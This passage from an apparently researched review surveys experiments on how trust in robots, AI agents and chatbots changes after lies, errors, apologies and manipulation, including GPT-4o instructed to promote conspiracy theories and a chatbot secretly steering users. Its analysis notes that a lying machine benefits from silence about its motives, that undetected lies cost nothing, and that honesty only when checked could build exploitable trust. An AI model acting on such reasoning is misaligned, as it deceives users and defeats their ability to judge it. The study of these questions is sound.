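Rogers and colleagues find their result troubling. They think that people assume false information from a robot is a system error, and that a short apology does not correct this assumption. A company whose robot deceived people on purpose could exploit the assumption, and would lose trust if it admitted the deception.

As in the earlier worked example, a false statement that might be an honest error damages trust far less than a proven lie, so a machine that has lied does best if it says nothing about its reasons.

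People seem to assume by default that robots can't lie, but drop that belief when they learn more. In an experiment reported in *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), people who read about a robot that set out to mislead someone were willing to say it intended to deceive. They called its statement a lie about as readily as they did a human speaker's, and blamed the robot about as much. The vague apology in the driving study probably worked because it left the robot's intention unclear. Admitting the lie did extra harm in that study, which it should not have done if people thought robots were incapable of lying.

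The result is also odd by the standards of apologies between people. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components that research on people associates with effective apologies, including accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, admitting that it was morally wrong and promising to change. The bare apology had only the list's first component, a word such as "sorry".

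Harland and colleagues argue that a good apology also gives information that helps the other person adjust their trust and expectations. The robot's bare apology raised trust the most but gave the driver almost no information for judging the robot. A driver who blamed a faulty sensor might have it replaced, and would then hear the same lie in the next emergency. If the aim is calibrated trust, a reply with a lower trust rating can be better.

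It is unclear what happens if the driver later discovers that the warning was deliberate. Among people, a denial works well while guilt is uncertain but badly once it is proven, and an evasive apology might follow the same pattern. The 2023 experiment covers only one drive, but Rogers later studied the aftermath of robot deception and how people deal with deceptive agents over time in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024).

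### A robot that broke its promise

In the experiment by Sebo and colleagues, people could retaliate against a robot. Each of the 82 participants sat opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and played ten one-minute rounds of a game in which both shot at asteroids for points. Players occasionally won a bonus that they could use either to blast every asteroid on the screen, which earned participants about 90 points on average, or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, which earned them about 58.

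Before round three, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but then froze them anyway. With half the participants it cried out that it had hit the wrong button, and with the other half it cheered. After the round, it either apologised or denied pushing the button. The denial after the cheer was as plain a lie as any in the robot experiments, since the participant had just heard Echo celebrate.

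In the next round, participants got a bonus they could use to freeze the robot. When Echo had cheered and then denied it, 12 of 20 froze it, compared with 6 of 20 when it had cheered and apologised. After the supposed slip, 6 of 21 froze it following a denial and 3 of 21 following an apology. The difference between the first two groups fell just short of statistical significance, but across all participants, both the deliberate breach and the denial clearly led to more retaliation. Participants who retaliated typically gave up about 30 points by doing so.

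The anger had faded by participants' second and third bonuses, in rounds six and nine, when those who had experienced a deliberate breach were no more likely to freeze Echo than those who had experienced a slip.

In ratings collected after the game, trust was highest, at 3.54 out of 7, when Echo had blamed the wrong button and apologised. It was 2.73 when Echo had blamed the button and then denied pushing it, and 2.88 when it had cheered and then apologised. Trust in the robot that cheered and lied about it did not differ significantly from trust in any of the others, although that robot had provoked the most retaliation. Sebo and colleagues suggest that participants retaliated on impulse but judged the robot more calmly when rating it. Participants had also seen Echo choose the harmless bonus in round eight, so the ratings partly measure their response to its better behaviour.

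Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that Echo had lied to them. The average was 5.56 out of 7, and those who agreed more strongly trusted Echo less. After the deliberate breach, agreement averaged 6.50 if Echo apologised and 5.05 if it denied everything, even though the denial was another lie. The apology repeated that Echo had made a promise and broken it, which may have removed any doubt that it had lied. This fits the driving study, in which admitting the lie also reduced trust in the robot.

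Twenty participants felt that they had promised in return not to freeze Echo, and 90 per cent of them never did, even though Echo had broken its own promise. Among the other participants, 52 per cent never froze Echo. Sebo and colleagues think that those who made promises may simply have been more trusting.

The experiment can't show how much trust Echo won back, because participants didn't rate it before the breach and no group played with a robot that kept its word. Other robot studies have produced conflicting results on whether apology or denial works better. Kox and colleagues cite some in which denial worked better after a breach of integrity and apology worked better after a failure of ability, and another that found the opposite.

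*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small laboratory study, measured trust in a humanoid robot before and after a breach. Moral trust fell sharply, while performance trust did not change significantly. Overall trust rose after the robot tried to repair it. Technical faults left usable data from only 14 participants, too few to be confident that performance trust had not fallen.

### Apologies and explanations after errors

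When a robot has made an honest error, admitting the cause is less risky. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025), a dissertation on trust in artificial teammates, includes an experiment in which an agent in a military video game failed to detect an approaching enemy. The agent then expressed regret, explained the failure, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and it recovered more when the agent also gave an explanation.

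In the driving study, explaining a lie also worked better than merely admitting it. In the study of explosions in a military game, a guide that explained its risky choice did not regain its ratings for benevolence or integrity. Both results can hold because Rogers and colleagues compared one admission with another, while Kox and colleagues compared each rating with its earlier level. An explanation can work better than a bare admission and still restore little trust. The reasons also differed, since the car's assistant claimed to be protecting the driver, while the guide had put the mission ahead of the participant's safety.

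Explanations can also take time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them straight away and explained why to some of them. Trust fell by a similar amount at first in both groups, but it ended at an average of 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without. However, the robot had said nothing false, and it had a good reason for refusing that a user could come to accept.

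Esterwood and Robert compared four responses to a robot's mistakes in a simulated warehouse. The first results, from 2021, came from 164 participants who worked with either a humanlike or a machinelike robot. According to the University of Michigan, where the researchers work, explanations helped the robot's integrity rating most, for both kinds of robot. Promises did better than apologies, which did better than denials. This ranking is tentative because each group had only 19 to 24 people.

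*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) reports that a humanlike appearance made a robot's explanations more effective at restoring integrity ratings. But a humanlike robot got lower integrity ratings than a machinelike one when it apologised, denied the mistake or made a promise. Perhaps people expect a humanlike robot to account for itself, or find its regret less convincing than a machine's plain report, but the study wasn't designed to show why.

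### When the mistakes repeat

In a later warehouse experiment, Esterwood and Robert had the robot make three mistakes and respond to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The experiment had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan. After the third mistake, no response had fully restored ratings of the robot's ability or integrity. *When Robots Say No* reasonably objects that each new mistake may have come before trust had time to recover from the last. The experiment therefore shows that words did not make up for continued failure, but it is weaker evidence about a robot that errs three times and then works properly.

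The effect of a response also depended on the number of earlier mistakes. In a related analysis that Esterwood describes, responses had a significant effect on trust only after the second of three violations. There is no obvious reason why the second would differ, and the result needs to be replicated before it is used to design robots.

Promising not to repeat a mistake is risky for a machine that is likely to fail again. If a robot says "it won't happen again" and then repeats the mistake, it has also broken its word, and a failure of competence becomes closer to a breach of integrity. Warning people to expect more mistakes would avoid this. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues compared apologies that included a warning with apologies that included a promise, using a robot whose words and gestures repeatedly contradicted each other.

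People also become less willing to give a robot another chance after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90 per cent of participants were willing to try again after one failure, but only 63 per cent after two. The robot's apologies improved how people felt about the interaction more than what they believed about its reliability. The apologies also worked better when the robot had failed to deliver something than when it had failed to gather information, so they may work less well for chatbots, which mainly provide information.

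The repeated failures in all of these studies were mistakes, so it is unknown whether a robot's second lie would damage trust more or less than a second mistake.

### AI agents judging a teammate

AI systems increasingly work in teams and must decide whether to rely on one another. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this decision with a survival game for four agents. Three were copies of the language model under test, and the fourth, D, followed a script. Each agent knew the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team needed all four answers to escape. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, or submit all four answers at once. A correct submission freed the survivors, and a wrong one killed the agent that made it. If nobody submitted anything in a round, one agent died at random.

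Chen measured an agent's trust by how little it paid to check its teammates. So that a naturally cautious model would not look distrustful, Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Without memory, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.86 checks a game and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 5.30. With memory and a teammate that was always right, Opus made 1.33 and Sonnet made 2.20.

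D gave wrong answers in some of eleven games. The table covers only the games in which D was right, so it measures lingering suspicion.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |
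| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |

Chen's main conclusion about recovery is that two failures in a row cause more lasting suspicion than two failures spread apart. Both models aimed a much larger share of their checks at D when it had failed in games one and two than when it had failed in games one and five. An agent that only counted failures would treat the two records alike, and one that gave more weight to recent failures would be warier after the failures in games one and five. Chen suggests that adjacent failures, unlike scattered ones, form a story in which D is unreliable.

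But the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the adjacent failures mainly changed whom the models checked. The failures in games four and five, which were also adjacent, led both models to check more often than the scattered failures did, but Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D. That share is an average that includes the three good games before D first failed, which lowers it. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and reports no significance test comparing adjacent with scattered failures, so the effect is not yet well established but is worth following up.

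Opus seemed less suspicious of D when D's failures followed a good start, a pattern Lount and colleagues also found in human players. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at D if D had failed in games four and five, and 55 per cent if D had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead stayed more suspicious when the failures followed a good start. These two models also concentrated their checks on D after a single failure, whereas Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team.

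Too much suspicion was harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly six checks a game even when D was always right. In the games with failures, 99 per cent of its agents' deaths occurred because nobody had submitted an answer.

None of this involved deception. D's answers were wrong, but its teammates couldn't see them and had to infer a problem when two agents disagreed about a puzzle or a submission failed. With a small change, Chen's method could test lying by showing some agents a record that D had known the right answer and reported a different one.

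In *From Apology to Action* (2026), four language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they could apologise to each other after defecting, either at no cost or with the option of paying compensation. The offence was again selfish conduct without a lie.

### Chatbots that say sorry

The closest chatbot study is *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), in which 162 people compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a stock phrase, an explanation of the error and an expression of empathy. The chatbot had made a factual error, invented something or given a biased answer. People generally preferred the explanation, but they preferred empathy after a biased answer and had no clear preference after an invention.

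People had no preferred apology for invented answers, perhaps because an invented answer looks the same to the user as a lie and they didn't know whether to treat it as a fault or as dishonesty. But the study presented all three kinds of error as common mistakes by language models. It also measured which apology people liked better, and a preferred apology doesn't necessarily restore trust. In the driving study, the apology that restored the most trust was among the least informative.

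Robot research has the same gap. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi searched two large databases in early 2024, leaving out language models, and found only 16 studies that measured how people responded to being deceived by a robot. New work still tends to study errors rather than deception. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a joke helps a warehouse robot regain trust after a small mistake and whether it backfires after a serious one.

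No experiment appears to have compared a chatbot that confesses to a lie before anyone notices with one that confesses only when a user produces the evidence. Researchers also don't seem to have tested whether compensation helps after a chatbot lies, or followed users for weeks to see whether they start relying on the chatbot again.

It is also unclear who should apologise. Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot can't strictly deceive anyone, and that responsibility for its deception lies with the people who developed it. If users agree, an apology from the chatbot may do little, and they may want to hear from the company. Unlike a chatbot, a company can also withdraw the model, publish what went wrong or let outsiders test the replacement. When an executive had misled employees, his dismissal restored much of the trust in the company. Withdrawing a dishonest model might have a similar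 effect, or users might see it as the company blaming its own product.

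## Do people notice when a chatbot misleads them, and what changes when they are told?

People often don't notice when a chatbot misleads them. In recent experiments, they followed a chatbot's advice about as often when it was always wrong as when it was always right, unless they saw the correct answers. When people learn that a chatbot has misled them, they think less of its advice and trust AI systems in general slightly less. Researchers have not yet shown how much of this effect comes from learning that the chatbot was deceptive and how much from learning that it was wrong.

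### Advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to ignore bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was a language model. The researchers had told it which answer to argue for, and allowed it to make things up.

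In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer. "Feedback" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's view in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
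|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Sure, and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Sure, and correct | 38% | – | 48% |

The third experiment is the best test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Participants had also answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, people followed the adviser with a good record 67 per cent of the time and the one with a bad record 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often than the always-right one, though the difference could easily be chance.

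Feedback made people trust the bad adviser less and the good one more. After feedback confirmed that its first four answers were correct, the good adviser persuaded two-thirds of participants to abandon a correct answer to the fifth question. A chatbot that was honest whenever it expected its answers to be checked could build a similar record and then use it to mislead people.

Even feedback did not always protect people. In the first experiment, 61 per cent switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, though they could have kept their own. They had little confidence in their original answers, and the adviser argued well. In the third experiment, a conversation changed people's answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a one-line hint with no argument.

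The fourth experiment, in which participants always received feedback, compared language models with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with the models 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. The models were already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, so some of the loss after a discovered lie may correct trust that was too high.

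All of this comes from short sessions in which nobody was paid for correct answers. People might be more careful with a medical or financial decision. But outside the laboratory they rarely get the correct answer right after the advice, and they often ask chatbots about things they can't check themselves.

### Noticing a falsehood without distrusting its source

People noticed some falsehoods, mainly when they already knew the truth. Jones and colleagues estimate from all four experiments that participants who were 90 per cent sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to adopt a false answer from a chatbot than a true one. When they were 50 per cent sure, the difference was about one point. People who said they had studied the subject resisted false answers no better than others, while those who enjoyed thinking hard resisted them slightly better.

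Rejecting a chatbot's false claim did not make people warier of it. In the third experiment, participants without feedback who initially disagreed with the chatbot in one of the first four conversations adopted its view 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation, participants whose chatbot had always been wrong followed it as often as those whose chatbot had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

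### Was it wrong, or was it lying?

People who find out that a chatbot gave a false answer don't necessarily know whether it was meant to deceive them. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. They rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for deliberate deception. For the adviser that was right half the time, both ratings were 4.9. Participants knew from the feedback that something was wrong but couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

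Participants might have been even less suspicious if nobody had asked, since the question raised the possibility of deception. But some people suspected deception without changing their behavior. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as more deceptive than the always-right one after talking to it, although they had followed both chatbots' advice equally often.

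The fall from 48 to 21 per cent therefore shows what happened when people learned that an adviser had been wrong. They didn't learn that it had lied until the debriefing at the end, and Jones and colleagues did not measure trust after that. A simple change would be to debrief half the participants before the fifth conversation, so that they knew the earlier falsehoods were deliberate. Any further fall in reliance among them would then be due to learning about the deception.

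Everyday users seem to favour an innocent explanation when a chatbot misleads them. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who said it had given them deceptive answers. After receiving such answers, 54.1 per cent carried on using it, 38.6 per cent used it less and 7.3 per cent stopped.

These figures are weak evidence about lying, because the survey counted any false or misleading answer as deceptive, whatever its cause. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54 per cent) and outdated ones (47 per cent), while only 16 per cent of users reported fabricated stories. The survey also included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so it missed anyone who had given up on it earlier.

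Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of these users in early 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT did not deceive people on purpose, and one of them attributed its false answers to "incompetence". Four had lost trust in it after finding inaccuracies, but a few others had come to trust it more as they found it useful. Eight used it less for the kind of task in which it had let them down.

These users were probably right that most of the false answers were errors. But people who are used to blaming a chatbot's false answers on incompetence would probably blame a real lie on incompetence too. The robot in the previous section that said "sorry" without admitting its lie benefited from a similar assumption.

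### A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories

An undiscovered deception may even increase trust. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory.

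In the first of three studies, with 1,092 participants, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in the second study.

Participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" before and after the conversation. In the first study, agreement rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among those whose chatbot had argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 points among those whose chatbot had argued against it. People also considered the chatbot promoting the theory more collaborative, its arguments stronger, and its bias no greater than the other's. Costello and colleagues suggest that people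 may have liked it better because it supported an idea they already found partly credible.

The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for the theory that the chatbot might have given them false or misleading information. After answering questions to show that they understood this, participants talked to an AI assistant that had read the first conversation and corrected its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. (The rise and fall don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated them separately.) In the second study, belief fell by 14.6 points and also ended below its starting level.

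### Why did people accept the correction?

A chatbot delivered the correction minutes after another chatbot had misled the same people. In the first study, both chatbots were the same model with different instructions. If learning of the deception had made participants distrust everything a chatbot told them, the second conversation should have had little effect.

One explanation is that participants blamed the first chatbot, or the people who had instructed it, and did not hold the deception against the second. They may also have found the correction's arguments convincing without trusting the chatbot that made them. But the researchers had already sent participants a message telling them that some of the earlier claims were false, and participants may have trusted the researchers more than either chatbot. No group got that message without the second conversation, so it is unclear how much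 of the 17.7-point fall the correcting chatbot caused.

The message also explained that the deception was part of research on AI persuasion, which gave participants a reason to excuse the chatbot that they wouldn't have outside a study. Users who discovered that a company's chatbot had lied to sell them something might be less willing to listen to its next version.

Costello and colleagues report measuring only participants' belief in the conspiracy theory after the correction, not their trust in AI. The 0.51-point rise in trust therefore describes how participants felt before they learned of the deception. They could have accepted every correction and still left trusting AI less than when they arrived.

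### Telling people about a hidden aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured trust after a debriefing. Their 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters, such as managing money. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as making high-risk financial decisions. It used tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority. This is deception about the chatbot's purpose, even if everything it says is true.

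After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click on them to see the wording, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants, who saw no warnings, moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the conclusion the chatbot was pushing. Those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points.

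The warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's character more than of its skill. Participants without warnings rated it 4.59 out of 7 for being ethical and 5.09 for being capable, compared with 2.81 and 4.09 among participants with warnings. This fits the idea that people judge manipulation mainly as a breach of integrity.

After these ratings, the researchers debriefed both groups, telling them that the chatbot had deliberately used manipulative tactics and what its hidden aim had been. The table shows average ratings out of 7. For the first two rows, participants gave the "before" rating between the conversation and the debriefing. For the other four, which concern AI assistants in general, they gave it before the conversation.

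| Statement | No warnings: before | No warnings: after debriefing | Warnings: before | Warnings: after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 | 4.52 | 4.83 | 4.26 |
| They give useful and competent advice | 5.26 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 4.84 |
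| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.61 | 4.18 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.29 | 2.99 | 3.47 | 3.07 |

The group that received no warning most closely resembles people who discover a deception afterwards. Their rating of the advice's accuracy fell by almost a full point, but their intention to act on it fell by only 0.61. Some may still have planned to follow the parts that seemed sensible. The researchers asked only about plans, so it is unknown whether anyone followed the advice.

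After the debriefing, both groups knew about the chatbot's hidden aim, but people who had seen warnings during the conversation still thought less of the advice than those who had not. The warnings had shown them, reply by reply, how the chatbot was trying to influence them, while the debriefing gave only a general account. Costello and colleagues' correction may have been so effective partly because it also addressed specific claims.

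General trust in AI fell much less than opinions of this chatbot's advice did. Among people who saw no warnings, the belief that AI assistants are honest about their aims fell the most, by 0.51 points. The belief that AI assistants have users' interests in mind hardly changed in that group, but it fell by 0.43 points among people who had seen the warnings. This was the only general attitude for which the two groups' losses clearly differed.

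Smith and colleagues attribute the loss of general trust to exposure to a manipulative chatbot. But they measured trust only before the conversation and after the debriefing, so they can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of learning what had happened. They also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, and answering the same questions twice or getting advice from any chatbot could have changed the ratings a little. Costello and colleagues found that trust rose before their debriefing, which suggests that the disclosure did more damage than the conversation, although the two studies used different chatbots, topics and questions.

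Most people did not confront the chatbot even after warnings told them it was manipulative. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages sent by the warned participants. About 40 per cent contained no resistance, 28 per cent disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study can't show how many would have ended the conversation, which might have been the most sensible response.

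None of these experiments compared people who were told that a chatbot had made a mistake with people who were told that it had deceived them about the same thing. Jones and colleagues revealed wrong answers, while the other two teams revealed deception. The tasks and measures differed too much to isolate the effect of deception by comparing the results.

### How easily can anyone detect the deception?

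People can recognise crude manipulation. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of their chatbot on 12 people, its intentions were often so obvious that participants recognised the manipulation without help. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main study.

Subtle manipulation is hard to identify, even for people who are looking for it. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies and agreed only moderately about its tactics and aims. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against the human labels. The main study avoided this problem by basing its warnings on the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. Ordinary users cannot see such a plan, and a company may not want to show it to them.

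Checking facts doesn't always expose deception. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot then sometimes refused to promote the conspiracy theory and was much less persuasive overall, but it still raised belief by 4.8 points, largely by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Even in the first study, belief rose by 13.4 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a user who looked up each claim would have found few false ones.

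A lie that nobody discovers costs the deceiver no trust, and one that somebody does discover may pass for an error. The earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. With its invented numbers, a proven lie lowered the manager's confidence in the assistant's honesty by 75 percentage points, while a false figure that might have been a mistake lowered it by about 4. Suppose the manager discovers a fifth of the assistant's lies and can prove that a tenth of those were deliberate. The average loss of confidence per lie is then

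0.2 × (0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 4) ≈ 2 points

If the manager checked every figure but could still prove intent in only a tenth of cases, the average loss would be about 11 points. If the manager still discovered only a fifth of the lies but could prove that all of those were deliberate, the average loss would be 15 points. On these numbers, evidence of what the assistant knew would increase the average loss from lying more than checking every figure would.

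## Does a lie told for a good reason cost less trust?

When people discover a lie that clearly helped the person who heard it, they trust the liar with money about as much as they trust someone who helped by telling the truth. But they are less willing to believe what the liar says than what an honest person says. A good motive also counts for much less when the liar only guessed what would help. No experiment appears to have measured trust after a lie that protects one person by deceiving another, which is the case that matters most for AI systems.

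### Lies that earn the listener money

In the trust game by Schweitzer and colleagues, the partner lied to get money and then kept it, so those results concern selfish lies. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) tested helpful lies in *Prosocial lies*, and they argue that earlier researchers blamed deception for damage that selfishness may have caused.

In their first experiment, 121 adults played two games online with the same partner. In the first game, the partner saw a coin land on heads and told the participant that it had landed on heads or tails. The participant then had to name a side, without knowing how the answer would affect anyone's pay. A correct answer paid the partner $2 and the participant nothing, while a wrong answer paid the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. A partner who lied therefore gave up 25 cents to get the participant a dollar.

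Participants then learned how the coin had landed and what the partner had known about the payments. In the second game, they could keep $1 or pass it to the same partner, who would receive $3 and could return half or nothing. After a lie, 56 per cent passed the dollar, compared with 32 per cent after the truth. Participants recognized the deception, rating the lying partner 5.37 out of 7 for deceptiveness and the honest one 2.88.

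Some participants may have been returning a favour, but people also passed money more often when their partner had told the same lie to somebody else. In that experiment, with another 257 people, 39 per cent passed money after the lie, compared with 21 per cent after the truth. In a further experiment with 293 people, where the lie either cost the liar nothing or earned the liar an extra 25 cents, 63 per cent passed money after the lie and 37 per cent after the truth.

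In all of these comparisons, the other person got nothing when the partner told the truth. The results therefore show that people prefer a helpful liar to an unhelpful truth-teller, but not that lying itself builds trust. To separate the two, Levine and Schweitzer ran two experiments in which the partner either gave up 25 cents to get someone else a dollar or gained 25 cents by costing that person a dollar. In each case, the partner did this either by lying or by telling the truth. The table shows the percentage of participants who then passed money to that partner.

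| Participants | Helped by lying | Helped by telling the truth | Harmed by lying | Harmed by telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 48 | 47 | 24 | 26 |
| 974 | 71 | 66 | 22 | 28 |

In the larger experiment, 47 per cent of participants passed money when they didn't know what their partner had done. More did so when they knew the partner had helped someone, and fewer did when they knew the partner had harmed someone. Whether the partner had lied made no significant difference. Lying did affect how much trust participants reported. They rated their trust in a selfish liar at 1.73 out of 7, compared with 2.18 for a selfish truth-teller.

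This seems to conflict with the earlier trust game, in which people trusted a liar less than a partner who had merely been selfish. But that difference appeared only as the partner began to behave well. Levine and Schweitzer measured trust only once, just after participants learned about the lie, so we can't tell whether a similar difference would appear after a helpful lie.

### The Rely-or-Verify game

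Passing money to a partner requires trust in the partner's generosity, while taking a partner's advice requires trust that the advice is true. Levine and Schweitzer designed the Rely-or-Verify game to measure this second kind of trust. The participant must report whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even. The partner knows the answer and sends a message that may be true or false. The participant can rely on the message or pay 50 cents to verify it.

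| | Message is true | Message is false |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relies | Participant $1.50, partner $0.75 | Participant $0, partner $1.50 |
| Participant verifies | Participant $1.00, partner $0.50 | Participant $1.00, partner $0 |

If the message has a probability p of being true, relying on it earns the participant 1.50p dollars on average. Verifying always earns $1. Relying therefore pays better only when p is above two-thirds. The partner does best by telling a lie that the participant believes, and worst by telling one that the participant checks. If both players cared only about money and reasoned perfectly, the partner would tell the truth two-thirds of the time and the participant would rely on the message 40 per cent of the time. (The paper's main text gives one-third for the partner, but its appendix derives two-thirds.)

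In the main experiment, 457 participants read about four coin-flip games that their partner had played with other people. The partner had either lied every time, which always got the other person more money, or told the truth every time, even when it cost both players money. Participants then played either the trust game or Rely-or-Verify with that partner.

In the trust game, 57 per cent passed money to the helpful liar and 40 per cent to the truth-teller. In Rely-or-Verify, 37 per cent relied on the liar and 57 per cent on the truth-teller. The same four lies increased trust in the partner's kindness but reduced trust in the partner's word.

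Levine and Schweitzer describe this as harm to trust, but the liar did worse only compared with someone who had a perfect record. In a pilot study, 31 per cent of participants relied on a partner they knew nothing about. The pilot recruited people differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people treated the helpful liar much like a stranger, without the added trust that honesty would have earned.

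Surprisingly, the liar's record didn't reassure people more. A false message about the jar costs the participant money, so someone who lies only to help others has no reason to send one. Participants who believed the partner was kind could have relied on the message. Many may have concluded that a person who lies for good reasons will also lie for bad ones, or they may not have been sure enough of the partner's kindness to rely on it.

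The partner's record was also extreme, with lies in all four games. One helpful lie after years of honesty might damage trust much less. Levine and Schweitzer didn't test this, and they note that helpful lies could do long-term harm if the liar gets a reputation for dishonesty.

### When the liar only guesses what would help

The liar in the coin game knew that a dollar was better for the other player than nothing, but a doctor who gives a dying patient a falsely hopeful prognosis has to guess whether the patient would rather know the truth. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) define such lies as those that are meant to help but depend on the liar's assumptions about what is good for the other person. They ran seven studies with 2,260 participants. Lupoli's dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), reprints the paper.

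The researchers changed the coin game so that the lie led to a different prize, but not an obviously better one. In the first study, with 192 participants, one gamble offered a 50 per cent chance of $1 and the other a 25 per cent chance of $2.25. The lie could lead to either gamble, and the truth led to the other. An earlier group had found the two equally attractive. In a comparison condition, there was a single gamble and the lie doubled the participant's lottery tickets for it, so lying brought a plainly better prize.

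Participants then rated the sender's moral character on a scale that included trust. When the lie was plainly better for them, they rated the liar slightly higher than the truth-teller (4.54 versus 3.99 out of 7), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the sender had to guess what they wanted, they rated the liar lower than the truth-teller (3.62 versus 4.94).

The pattern held when the prizes were gift cards for McDonald's and Whole Foods, even though participants knew the sender earned nothing either way. It also held when the choice was between a chance of $10 now and a chance of $30 in three months. In that study, participants doubted the liar had meant well, felt the lie had violated their autonomy, and thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. Each belief partly explained the lower ratings.

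People may object to a paternalistic lie even when the liar correctly guesses what they want. In the fourth study, 223 participants said in advance which prize they preferred. Those who got it through a lie were less satisfied with it than those who got it through the truth. They were somewhat more satisfied than people who heard the truth and got the prize they didn't want (5.30 compared with 4.75), but this difference was only marginally significant.

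In later studies, some liars explained that they had meant to help, with messages such as "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." These messages softened some reactions to the lie but not others. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, saying "I only meant to help" did not improve the liar's moral standing, which makes sense because a selfish liar could say the same thing.

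These studies measured moral judgments and, in one case, willingness to punish the sender, but not whether people would pass money to a paternalistic liar or rely on the liar's next message. Participants rated paternalistic liars' character low, so a paternalistic lie is unlikely to raise trust as a clearly helpful one did, but the size of any loss is unknown.

### A robot that lies to a patient

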